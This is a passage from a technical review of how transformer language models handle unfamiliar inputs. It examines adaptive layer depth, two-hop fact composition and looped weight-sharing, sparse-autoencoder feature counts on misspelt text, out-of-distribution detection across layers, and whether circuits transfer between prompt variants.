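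Fine-tuning did not include the stories of 11 to 15 hops, so they test distribution shift as well as difficulty. The models that showed the clearest adaptive depth did worse on them. Curth and colleagues suggest that a fully fine-tuned model already uses all its layers on the trained lengths and has none left for longer stories. Full fine-tuning may instead have damaged the models more than LoRA did. GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 15.6 on Wikipedia text before fine-tuning, 15.7 after LoRA and over 1,000 after full fine-tuning. A model that has become this much worse at predicting ordinary English may also have learned a narrower solution to the puzzles.

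The longer stories also needed larger families, and because each family tree had only three generations, their chains contain more siblings. Adding a sibling to a chain usually doesn't change the answer, so a 15-hop story may not require five more reasoning steps than a 10-hop one. The LoRA models solved stories at similar depths regardless of length, so their success on unfamiliar lengths is not evidence that unfamiliarity itself requires more layers.

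Fine-tuning had less effect in Csordás and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic and found a marginal increase in depth, limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one Curth and colleagues used, which may have kept the model closer to its original behaviour. Small transformers that they trained from scratch on arithmetic used deeper layers for later steps, although this finding rests on visual inspection of a few examples. If the finding is correct, transformers don't have to use a fixed depth, and the fixed depth may come from pretraining on general text.

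### Searching for a better path through the layers

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for the layers a model needs to answer each question. They kept the weights of Llama and OLMoE models fixed and allowed the search to skip or repeat blocks of up to four layers. The search ran 200 simulations per question, rewarding layer sequences that gave the correct answer and penalising long ones. On the hardest of five levels of DART-Math, a mathematics benchmark, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 12.4% to 47.8%.

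The successful paths used the layers more evenly on harder problems, particularly in the 8-billion-parameter models. Paths that corrected a wrong answer tended to be shorter than paths that preserved a right one, so the more even use does not mean that harder problems needed more layers.

These paths show what the layers can do in another arrangement, but the model always runs every layer once, in order. The search also has access to the correct answer, which the model does not. Questions in ARC, another of the benchmarks, usually have four options. If every altered path produced a random guess, the chance that at least one of 200 was right would be 1 − 0.75^200, or practically 100%. All six models reached exactly 95.8% on the easier half of ARC, from starting scores between 24.8% and 76.0%. These identical results seem to reflect a limit of the search more than the models' hidden ability.

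Layer use is more even on hard problems, but reasoning may not be the cause. The original path is perfectly even because it uses each layer once. If few altered paths solve a hard problem, the search may stay closer to the original, which would also make layer use more even.

Li and colleagues also report that the larger models used their layers more evenly, with an entropy of 3.46 compared with 3.33 for the smaller ones. Perfectly even use would give an entropy of ln 32 ≈ 3.47 for a model with 32 layers and ln 28 ≈ 3.33 for one with 28, so the difference in layer count is enough to explain the gap. These entropies also don't show whether layer use differs between easy and hard problems.

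### Facts stored in only some layers

A synthetic experiment in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) separates familiarity from difficulty much better. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, so they controlled everything it saw. Each of 2,000 entities had 20 random relations to other entities, for 40,000 facts in total. The model also learned from two-hop questions that combine two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the birth year of Barack's wife. Michelle is the bridge between the two facts.

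The training data contained every fact individually, but the researchers excluded 5% of the facts from all two-hop examples. They then tested the model on two-hop questions that combine these held-out facts. These questions should be no harder than the familiar ones, because they have the same number of steps and the researchers chose the facts at random. They are unfamiliar because the model has never had to combine these facts.

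The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered fewer than 10% of new questions about familiar facts. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly. This delay between fitting the data and generalising is called grokking. Accuracy on combinations of held-out facts stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

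Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to trace how the model answers familiar questions. The lower layers look up the first fact, and by layer 5 the vector at the first relation ("wife") contains the bridge, Michelle. The upper layers then use the bridge and the second relation to look up the answer, 1964. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact that serves as a second step.

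Training favours these copies for familiar facts because they reduce how much the model has to store. In one setting, the training data had nine two-hop examples for each of the 38,000 familiar facts. Memorising every two-hop answer along with all 40,000 facts would mean storing 382,000 items. The two-step method needs at most 78,000: all 40,000 facts in the lower layers and a second copy of the 38,000 familiar ones. A held-out fact is never used as the second step in training, so training doesn't push the model to copy it to higher layers.

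On questions about held-out facts, the layer 5 vectors still contained the bridge and the second relation, as they did for familiar ones, so the first step had worked in the same layers as before. The upper layers received the necessary information but had not stored the fact to look up, so the failure didn't come from using too few layers.

Results from a separate task support this account. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer to compare two entities, for instance by age, and it succeeded on held-out facts. Patching suggested that it looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in higher layers. It therefore needed only one copy of each fact, which the lower layers already stored.

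*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) narrowed down where the failure occurs by using almost the same set-up but testing the two steps separately. The model generalised when only the first fact was held out, but failed whenever the second was. Layer-specific storage predicts this result, because the lower layers store every fact.

Zhang and colleagues add that the upper layers do little when the model learns a fact individually. The lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5, and a linear map is enough to turn the vector there into the final one. Learning individual facts therefore doesn't train the upper layers to look facts up. To test this, they trained only the upper layers further, presenting the held-out facts as hidden vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had been failing. The result also fits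 Wang and colleagues' simpler account, since the extra training gives the upper layers the facts they lacked.

### Sharing weights across layers

If the problem is that the upper layers lack their own copy of a fact, giving both halves of the model the same weights should help. Wang and colleagues tried this by making the last four layers identical to the first four. The model began to answer questions about held-out facts, though it learned to do so much more slowly than for familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues obtained these accuracies with a similar design, which they call a looped architecture because the vectors pass through the same layers twice:

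| Model and data | Only first fact held out | Only second fact held out | Both held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, facts in ordinary language | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, facts in ordinary language | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Shared weights help only if the second pass can use the result of the first. The lower layers learn to look up facts about Michelle from the token for her name, so the bridge's vector needs to have a similar form. In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary transformer, the bridge's vector at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the same entity's vector at layer 1, compared with 0.81 in the looped model. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that looped transformers compose facts imperfectly outside their training distribution, and that making the intermediate vector more like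 a token's input vector closed the gap without further training. The training data may also matter. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) links successful transfer to data in which familiar and unfamiliar facts share a representation aligned by position.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a plain looped model could still fail almost completely, correctly answering at most 1.2% of questions about facts never used in combinations. Their training data had fewer two-hop examples per familiar fact, with two compared to about seven in Zhang and colleagues' study. However, the model also correctly answered fewer than a third of new questions about familiar facts. It had barely learned to combine facts, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of shift.

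Zhang and Chen then built a family of looped models that explicitly pass the bridge to the second loop as a token's input vector. Two of the three versions answered nearly all the unfamiliar questions when trained only to predict answers. But when trained to predict every token, as language models are, the best version reached an average peak accuracy of 78% and then declined, with final accuracies between 14% and 86% across runs. They traced the decline to the second step, since the model could still recall both facts.

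The training objective also mattered when Csordás and colleagues tested MoEUT, a transformer that shares weights across layers, on arithmetic. They measured its accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training:

| Model | Trained to predict questions and answers | Trained to predict answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

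MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformer under both kinds of training, but it did better on the longer problems only when training didn't require it to predict the questions. Using more depth therefore didn't guarantee better results on unseen lengths. These problems are both longer and less familiar than the training ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliarity.

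## More sparse-autoencoder features on corrupted inputs

Many researchers study what a layer's vectors represent with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each hidden vector as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Suresh and colleagues found that misspelt text activates more SAE features than clean text, and they conclude that language models infer "spurious concepts" from unfamiliar inputs. But the SAE in their main experiment was trained only on clean text, so the extra features may reflect the SAE's own difficulty with unfamiliar vectors.

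### How a sparse autoencoder represents a vector

An SAE turns a hidden vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, and then uses z to reconstruct x:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every entry of z is zero or positive. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

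‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so most entries of z are zero for any given input. Researchers choose λ, and a larger value gives fewer active features but usually a less accurate reconstruction.

The feature count, often written L0, is the number of non-zero entries in z. Many features respond to something recognisable, so papers often describe the count as a number of concepts, but it depends on the SAE as well as on the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an SAE mixes up separate concepts if its typical count is too low or too high, and that the count is too low in most commonly used SAEs. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs for base and fine-tuned language models. The SAEs for the fine-tuned models had much lower counts and errors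 on average. Those for the base models were still far better at detecting machine-written text, so neither the count nor the error is a reliable guide to how useful the features are.

A two-dimensional example shows why a higher count is hard to interpret. Suppose every ordinary vector points in the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the SAE has learned one feature for each direction. Every ordinary vector then activates one feature. A new vector, (0.7, 0.7), activates both, and the SAE can reconstruct it perfectly. The count is 2 whether the model is representing both familiar concepts at once or a single concept for which the SAE has no feature. Another new vector, (−1, 0), activates no features and has a large reconstruction error, so an unfamiliar vector doesn't always raise the count.

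### Typos in a small language model

Suresh and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at each of the eight layers of their small GPT-2, using the same typo-free stories they had trained the model on. They then added typos to 50 new stories, one per affected word. Each typo swapped two neighbouring characters, replaced a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changed the capitalisation. They repeated the test with 50 random sets of typos.

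At layer 6, the number of distinct features active over a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text. Extra tokens can't explain the increase, because this model reads single characters and the typos don't change a word's length.

Some of the typos changed more than one character, though. The capitalisation errors sometimes inverted the case of a whole word, and in a character-level model, changing "dog" to "DOG" replaces every token in the word.

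The result also depends on counting features over the whole story. Suppose each of 100 tokens activates 20 features. The number of different features could be anywhere from 20, if every token activates the same ones, to 2,000, if no two tokens share any. Clean stories repeat many words with the same spelling, while in a corrupted story "the" may appear as "hte", "thr" and "THE". The total could therefore rise because the tokens are more varied, even if each token activates no more features than before. Showing that individual vectors need more features would require comparing the average count per token.

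### Typos in exam questions

The next test used Llama 3.1 8B and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Suresh and colleagues put typos in the questions and left the instructions and worked examples intact. They also tested two OpenAI models, whose internal vectors they could not inspect, and repeated part of the experiment on MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to avoid questions that models have seen in training. The table gives accuracy by the share of words with typos. The paper gives the missing values only in graphs.

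| Model | Exam | No typos | 5% of words | 75% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 66.7% | 51.0% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 82.1% | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | MMLU | 91.3% | 86.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-CF | 53.7% | – | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU-CF | 65.3% | – | 59.5% |

Typos in only 5% of words lowered Llama's score on MMLU by 15.7 points, while typos in 75% of words lowered its score on MMLU-CF by 7.4 points. The researchers repeated the test on MMLU-CF to check that memorised questions don't explain the whole effect, and the drop there supports them. But the smaller drop, despite many more typos, suggests that memorisation could explain a good part of the 15.7 points, since a typo may stop a model from recognising a question it has seen before.

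Llama's feature count at layer 19 rose with the number of typos on both exams, by up to 10.2% on MMLU-CF. This increase is harder to interpret than the one in the small model, because Llama's tokenizer often splits a misspelt word into more tokens than the correct spelling, and more tokens can activate more features. However, this SAE's training data is more likely to have included many typos, because the company Goodfire trained it on Llama's vectors for a large set of real chatbot conversations.

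### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error and feature activity into one number, the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and p_i is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. The second term gives rare features more weight. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, one active on 10% has 2.2, and one active on half has zero. The score also depends on how strongly each feature is active, so it can rise even if the number of active features stays the same.

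At layer 6 of the small model, the average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words. Texts in other styles also scored higher, with averages of 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. The score therefore rises with correctly spelt but unfamiliar text as well as with typos.

The researchers compared the energy score with two older measures, entropy and the Mahalanobis distance. Entropy measures uncertainty. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the centre of the training vectors, allowing for how much those vectors vary in each direction. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with typos scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

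| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The Mahalanobis distance does nearly as well as the energy score without using an SAE. So typos move the model's own vectors, and the change isn't just a product of the SAE. But one can also detect most of the shift without dividing the vectors into concepts.

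The energy score also helped choose training data. The researchers sorted misspelt stories into ten equal groups by score, fine-tuned the small model on each group separately, and tested it on misspelt stories of every kind. They excluded the typos from the training loss so that the model would learn to process them without producing them. At layer 6, training on stories above the 70th percentile gave a final loss over 3% lower than training on the lowest tenth. Training on the highest-scoring stories also took two-thirds as many steps to reach the lowest group's loss. The gains were minimal in Llama, probably because its training data already contained many typos.

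This is evidence that the score can be used to find informative examples. It doesn't show why they are informative, because stories that differ more from the original training data should teach the model more whether or not they trigger spurious concepts. The pattern also varied by layer. In the middle layers, stories with intermediate scores tended to be the most useful.

### Whether the model infers spurious concepts

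The claim about spurious concepts requires that the extra features stand for concepts the model represents, and that those concepts be wrong for the input. An experiment in *Llama Scope* (2024) suggests that an SAE can produce extra features when neither condition holds. Its SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B were trained on 1,024-token sequences. On 8,192-token documents, the average feature count rose from 50 to 55, and the reconstruction error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. Meta built Llama 3.1 to handle much longer documents, so the text was probably more unfamiliar to the SAE than to the model. The 10% rise in feature count is about as large as the one typos caused on MMLU-CF, although the two studies used different SAEs and counted features differently.

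*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that nothing in an SAE's training ensures that its features keep their meaning on new data, and finds that SAE features can miss information in the original vectors. On a small set of photographs, a supervised linear classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.998 from the original vectors, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 and 0.752 for two types of SAE. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the methods did not receive the same supervision. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that SAE features for recognising answerable questions transfer inconsistently between domains.

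As a control, Suresh and colleagues retrained the SAE from three random starting points, which usually produces different individual features, and got nearly identical results. This rules out an accident of one SAE, but all three were trained on clean text and could share the same difficulty with typos. A stronger control, which they don't report, would be an SAE trained on both clean and misspelt stories. If it needed no more features for the misspelt stories than for the clean ones, the original increase would probably reflect a poor fit between the clean-trained SAE and misspelt text.

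Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also report a sharp rise in active features when GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B process inputs far from ordinary text, such as random noise. This suggests that the pattern isn't specific to one model or to typos. The cause is still unclear, because an SAE trained on ordinary text should find noise even harder to reconstruct than typos.

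The nearest causal test comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), which found that pure noise reliably activates features that appear meaningful. The researchers then used steering, which changes a feature's strength to see how the output responds, and concluded that these features affect the model's behaviour. So at least some of the features triggered by unfamiliar inputs correspond to directions the model uses. But a feature that changes the output when amplified may have little effect at the strength it reaches on noise or misspelt text.

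The number of features is also a poor guide to their influence. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) increased the number of features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B from 16,384 to 1,048,576. Their measure of what the SAE could represent grew by a factor of 15.6, while their measure of its causal influence on the output grew by a factor of only 4.35. They varied the number of available features, not the number active on a shifted input, but a 30% increase in active features likewise need not increase their influence by 30%.

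To test whether extra features cause wrong answers, researchers could remove those features while the model reads misspelt questions and check whether accuracy recovers. They would also need to remove equally strong features that are active on clean text, because any change to the vectors might affect accuracy. Suresh and colleagues don't report this test. They did retrain Llama to make its features on shifted inputs, including adversarial prompts, more like its features on ordinary inputs.

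One of these experiments used Spoken-SQuAD, a set of questions about passages that contain speech-recognition errors. The researchers applied LoRA to the attention modules below layer 19, so that the SAE features for each faulty transcript moved towards the average for clean passages. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

| Passage | Before retraining | After retraining | Gain |
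|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty transcript | 49.5% | 58.3% | 8.9 points |
| Clean original | 60.0% | 67.9% | 7.9 points |

Suresh and colleagues note that, after retraining, accuracy on the transcripts came close to the original model's accuracy on clean text. But accuracy on clean passages rose almost as much, so the gap between clean and faulty text shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. If the gain had come mainly from removing features caused by transcription errors, accuracy on clean passages should have risen much less. The retraining may have helped more generally, for example by making the answers shorter and more likely to match exactly.

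### Feature changes across versions of a prompt

Features can also change when the request stays the same and the text contains no errors. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 English prompts in six ways, including small punctuation and word changes, an added irrelevant sentence, and a formatting wrapper around the request. They used 27 SAEs for eight language models to compare feature strengths at the same token before and after each change. For each type of change, they looked for features whose strength changed a lot and in a consistent direction.

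Changes to the context or wrapper moved these features more than small local edits did in all 27 SAEs. On new versions of the prompts, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for features chosen at random from the same candidate pool.

Adding an irrelevant sentence in ordinary English changed the features more than a punctuation edit did, even though such a sentence is hardly out-of-distribution for a language model. This makes sense because attention brings information from the added sentence into the token under study. The size of a feature change therefore doesn't measure how unfamiliar an input is, so a study of typos should compare them with harmless changes of similar size, such as correctly spelt synonyms.

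Mei and Ma also tested whether the changes affect a simple classifier that uses SAE features to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Restoring about 20 features to their original strengths reversed about 72% of the errors caused by the altered prompts. However, they changed only the classifier's inputs and did not intervene on the language model, so the test doesn't show that these features affect the model's own answers.

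### More features and sparser vectors

In their study of difficulty, Jin and colleagues found that harder inputs give a language model sparser final vectors, in which a few entries are much larger than the rest. This may seem to conflict with the increase in SAE features on misspelt text, but the two studies measured different things. Jin and colleagues varied difficulty and measured sparsity at the last token of the final layer, using Top-k Energy, the share of a vector's squared length held by its largest entries. Suresh and colleagues instead varied spelling and counted SAE features over a whole text at intermediate layers. Jin and colleagues also found that lengthening the context made little difference to sparsity in intermediate layers, so their results don't predict fewer features at layer 6 of the small model or layer 19 of Llama.

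Both findings could hold even for a single vector, because an SAE feature usually affects many entries at once. Suppose one feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and another has (0.8, −0.6). If only the first is active, with strength 1, the vector is (0.8, 0.6), and its largest entry accounts for 64% of its squared length. If both are active with strength 1, the vector is (1.6, 0), and its largest entry accounts for 100%. The second vector has twice as many active features but is sparser in Jin and colleagues' sense.

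Lengthening a vector without changing its direction can raise the feature count but leaves Top-k Energy unchanged. A feature is active only if its weighted sum of the vector's entries plus its bias, b_i, is positive. With a sum of 0.6 and a bias of −1, the feature is inactive, but doubling the vector raises the sum to 1.2 and activates it. If typos make the vectors longer, some of the extra features could appear without any change in the vectors' direction.

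A direct comparison would test one model on easy and hard versions of each question, each with and without typos. For every layer, researchers would calculate Top-k Energy, the feature count and the reconstruction error from the same vectors, first at the last token and then averaged over all tokens. They would need to train the SAEs on all four kinds of text, and a second run could scale every vector to the same length. If harder questions raised both the feature count and Top-k Energy at the last token of the final layer, the choice of coordinates would explain the apparent conflict. If typos raised the feature count while difficulty lowered it, the type of shift would explain the conflict.

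### Which layers reveal a shift

In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) used the activations at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to calculate a score for detecting shifted inputs. On average, images of new classes were easiest to detect towards the end of the network, while the initial layers were good at detecting corrupted images. No single layer was best for every dataset.

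Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a less clear pattern in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They trained SAEs on several layers and compared each test image's features with the average features of the model's predicted class. Low similarity suggested that the image was out of distribution. These SAEs keep a fixed number of features active, so the method can detect a change in which features are active but not an increase in their number.

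| Test images | Type of shift | Easiest to detect |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | changed appearance | in earlier layers |
| ImageNet-R (unusual pictures of familiar classes) | changed appearance | at the final layer |
| Textures (close-ups of surfaces) | new classes | in earlier layers |
| NINCO (objects from outside ImageNet's classes) | new classes | at the final layer |

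ImageNet-C and NINCO fit the idea that changed appearance shows up in early layers and new classes in late ones, but the other two datasets don't. Even a layer that detects only simple patterns can distinguish textures from most photographs of objects. ImageNet-R pictures may combine ordinary edges and colours in unusual ways. The best layer therefore seems to depend on which visual properties have changed, which the labels "new class" and "changed appearance" indicate only roughly.

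Knowing that some layer reveals a shift is also less useful without knowing in advance which one. When Guglielmo and Masana chose the best hidden layer using the test results, the AUROC for the new classes most similar to CIFAR-10 rose from 87.6% at the output to 90.3%. When they combined all the layers without using the test results, their best method reached only 85.1%. Karmacharya and colleagues had more success adding intermediate layers, which improved their detector on every dataset. Its average AUROC for new classes was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best alternative they tested on the transformer.

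Karmacharya and colleagues also tested the claim about spurious concepts more directly. GPT-5.5 labelled each SAE feature from the ordinary images that activated it most, then judged whether the labels of the most active features suited each test image. The labels suited ordinary images more often than shifted ones, especially in later layers. For new classes this is partly unavoidable, because a feature that recognises an ImageNet class will have the wrong label for anything else. An SAE with a fixed number of active features will also activate that many even when none suits the image. The mismatch on corrupted images of familiar classes is therefore more informative. The researchers still advise against a causal reading, because a mismatch in a late layer may result from a difference that arose earlier.

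Suresh and colleagues could detect typos at every layer of their small model. They used each layer's energy score to classify stories as clean or misspelt, then measured the agreement between layers with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. But the test was easy, with typos in 80% of words, and the layer 6 detector was up to 98.8% accurate. Two detectors that accurate would have a kappa of about 0.95 even if their mistakes were unrelated. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence about where in the model typos cause problems.

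A layer can also reveal a shift without contributing to any error. An early layer may separate foggy photographs of ships from clear ones because it represents fog accurately, and later layers may still recognise the ships. In the transformer that Karmacharya and colleagues studied, most corrupted images overlapped with ordinary ones at the final layer. They interpret this as a loss of information that could have helped to detect the shift. That is a fair description if the goal is detection, but the overlap may help classification, since foggy and clear ships should have similar final representations.

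## Whether the same circuits are reused on changed inputs

A distribution shift can change a model's hidden vectors without changing how the model computes its answer. A model that still answers correctly may be using the same components in the same way, using them differently, or using other components. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by comparing circuits, the parts of a model that together carry out a task. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) reported that a small language model reuses all of one circuit, and adds some connections, when the wording of a prompt changes. Two studies from 2026 make such results harder to interpret. In one, circuits often failed to carry over between versions of the same task, and in the other, circuits that looked different were interchangeable.

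### How researchers find and compare circuits

Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and can take information from different tokens. To look for circuits, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and the feedforward blocks. An edge connects a node to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. A circuit is a set of edges that alone can reproduce most of the model's performance on a task.

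Researchers find circuits by ablating edges. ACDC, a widely used automatic method, goes through the edges one at a time and discards those whose removal changes the output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold. The result depends on whether the removed signal is replaced with zero, its average over many prompts, or the signal from a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information. A faster method, EAP-IG, estimates each edge's effect from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

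The usual measure of overlap between two circuits A and B is the Jaccard similarity, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. If each circuit were a random 5% of the model's edges, the overlap would be only about 0.03.

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. The simplest version divides the circuit's score on the task by the full model's score. Researchers often first subtract the score of the fully ablated model from both scores. A value of 1 is a perfect match. A value above 1 is also a mismatch, because the circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to describe. To test whether a circuit transfers, researchers find it on one set of inputs and measure its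 faithfulness on another.

### The indirect-object circuit

Nainani and colleagues studied a circuit that *Interpretability in the wild* (2023) had described in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the indirect object, Mary. The 2023 paper proposed that the circuit finds the names, rules out any that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and name mover heads copy the other name to the output.

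The researchers wrote two variants that should defeat this method. The double variant adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. The triple variant also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice. The right answer is still Mary. The table gives the log probability of Mary minus that of John, averaged over 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
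|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Double | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Triple | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model scores lower on the variants but still gives Mary a higher probability than John. On the double prompts, its score of 2.118 means Mary is about eight times as probable as John (e^2.118 ≈ 8.3). Surprisingly, the circuit scores higher than the full model on both variants.

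The ablation procedure explains this. In the base prompt, only John occurs twice, so the circuit includes paths to the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but not from other words. When Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on the double prompts, they replaced everything outside it with average values, as is standard. This removed the signal from the second "Mary", which in the full model marks Mary as a repeated name and makes the model less likely to predict her. The isolated circuit marks only John as repeated, so it predicts Mary by a wide margin. For example, one inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the circuit. The faithfulness of 2.586 is therefore evidence that the original circuit describes the model badly on these prompts.

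Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit for each variant. Both new circuits had the same 26 nodes as the original and all 110 of its edges. The double circuit had 10 more edges, which carry the missing signal from the second "Mary", and the triple circuit had 20 more. The original edges therefore make up 92% of the edges in the double circuit and 85% of those in the triple.

Restoring the competing signal lowered the circuits' scores to 1.621 and 0.974. On the triple prompts, the circuit's score went from 1.95 above the full model's to 0.25 below it, a clear improvement. On the double prompts, it went from 0.60 above to 0.50 below, so the new circuit is barely more accurate.

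This result is close to the first of the three possibilities, in which the same components do the same jobs, except that here they have some additional inputs. However, all the prompts are simple English sentences, which are probably not very unusual for a model trained on web text. The shift is mainly between the prompts researchers used to find the circuit and those they used to test it, much as a probe can be tested on inputs that differ from its own training data but not from the model's.

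### Circuits that fail on other versions of a task

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuit reuse in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: the indirect-object task, recalling which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. The versions of each task differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. They then ran one version's circuit on another version, and counted a failure if it performed worse than the second version's own circuit by more than their estimate of sampling noise.

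| Transfer between two versions | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Works in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| Works in one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| Works in neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of versions of the indirect-object task did, so the extensive reuse found in the 2024 study does not hold for every change of prompt, even in the same model.

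Overlap differs little between the circuits that succeeded and those that failed. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.54 means that they share 70% of their edges, and 0.45 means 62%, so even circuits that failed in both directions had most of their edges in common.

Overlap was more informative in one set of tests on Qwen, where the model had to recall an object from a list. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits for neighbouring positions was 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 between those for the first and eighth.

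Rai and colleagues' test for transfer also has a weakness. It fails a circuit only if it falls short of the full model's performance, so a circuit that outperforms the model passes. The original indirect-object circuit would therefore pass on the double and triple prompts, even though it is a misleading account of the model there.

A circuit's high faithfulness on two sets of inputs doesn't prove that the model uses the same mechanism for both. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on a mixture of addition and box questions and obtained a single circuit for Llama, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on box questions, and the one found on box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both of the separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit,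 so it had combined much of both. A researcher who looks for a circuit on clean and shifted inputs together could also get a combined circuit and wrongly conclude that the model processes them alike.

### Different circuits for the same computation

To judge whether a difference between two circuits reflects a change of mechanism, one needs to know how much circuits differ when nothing relevant has changed. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the models' public pretraining data.

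Each input contains five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five tokens again. The model should predict the target next. The researchers drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands or from a control mixture, and ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each, which gave 75 circuits in all.

Most of the difference between circuits for different bands comes from the instability of the discovery method, ACDC. In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, while circuits from three runs on the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385. The same-band overlap was higher by a statistically reliable margin in all five models. When edges can substitute for one another, a small change in the inputs can change which ones ACDC keeps.

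Makou and colleagues then tested whether the circuits were functionally equivalent. On average, a circuit was only 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others. In the largest model, however, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, while circuits for the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the edges used for common ones. Rai and colleagues might well have counted such a pair as transferring in one direction only. Size can't explain their own 86 one-way pairs, because they compared circuits of equal size, but one-way transfer is still weak evidence for a separate mechanism.

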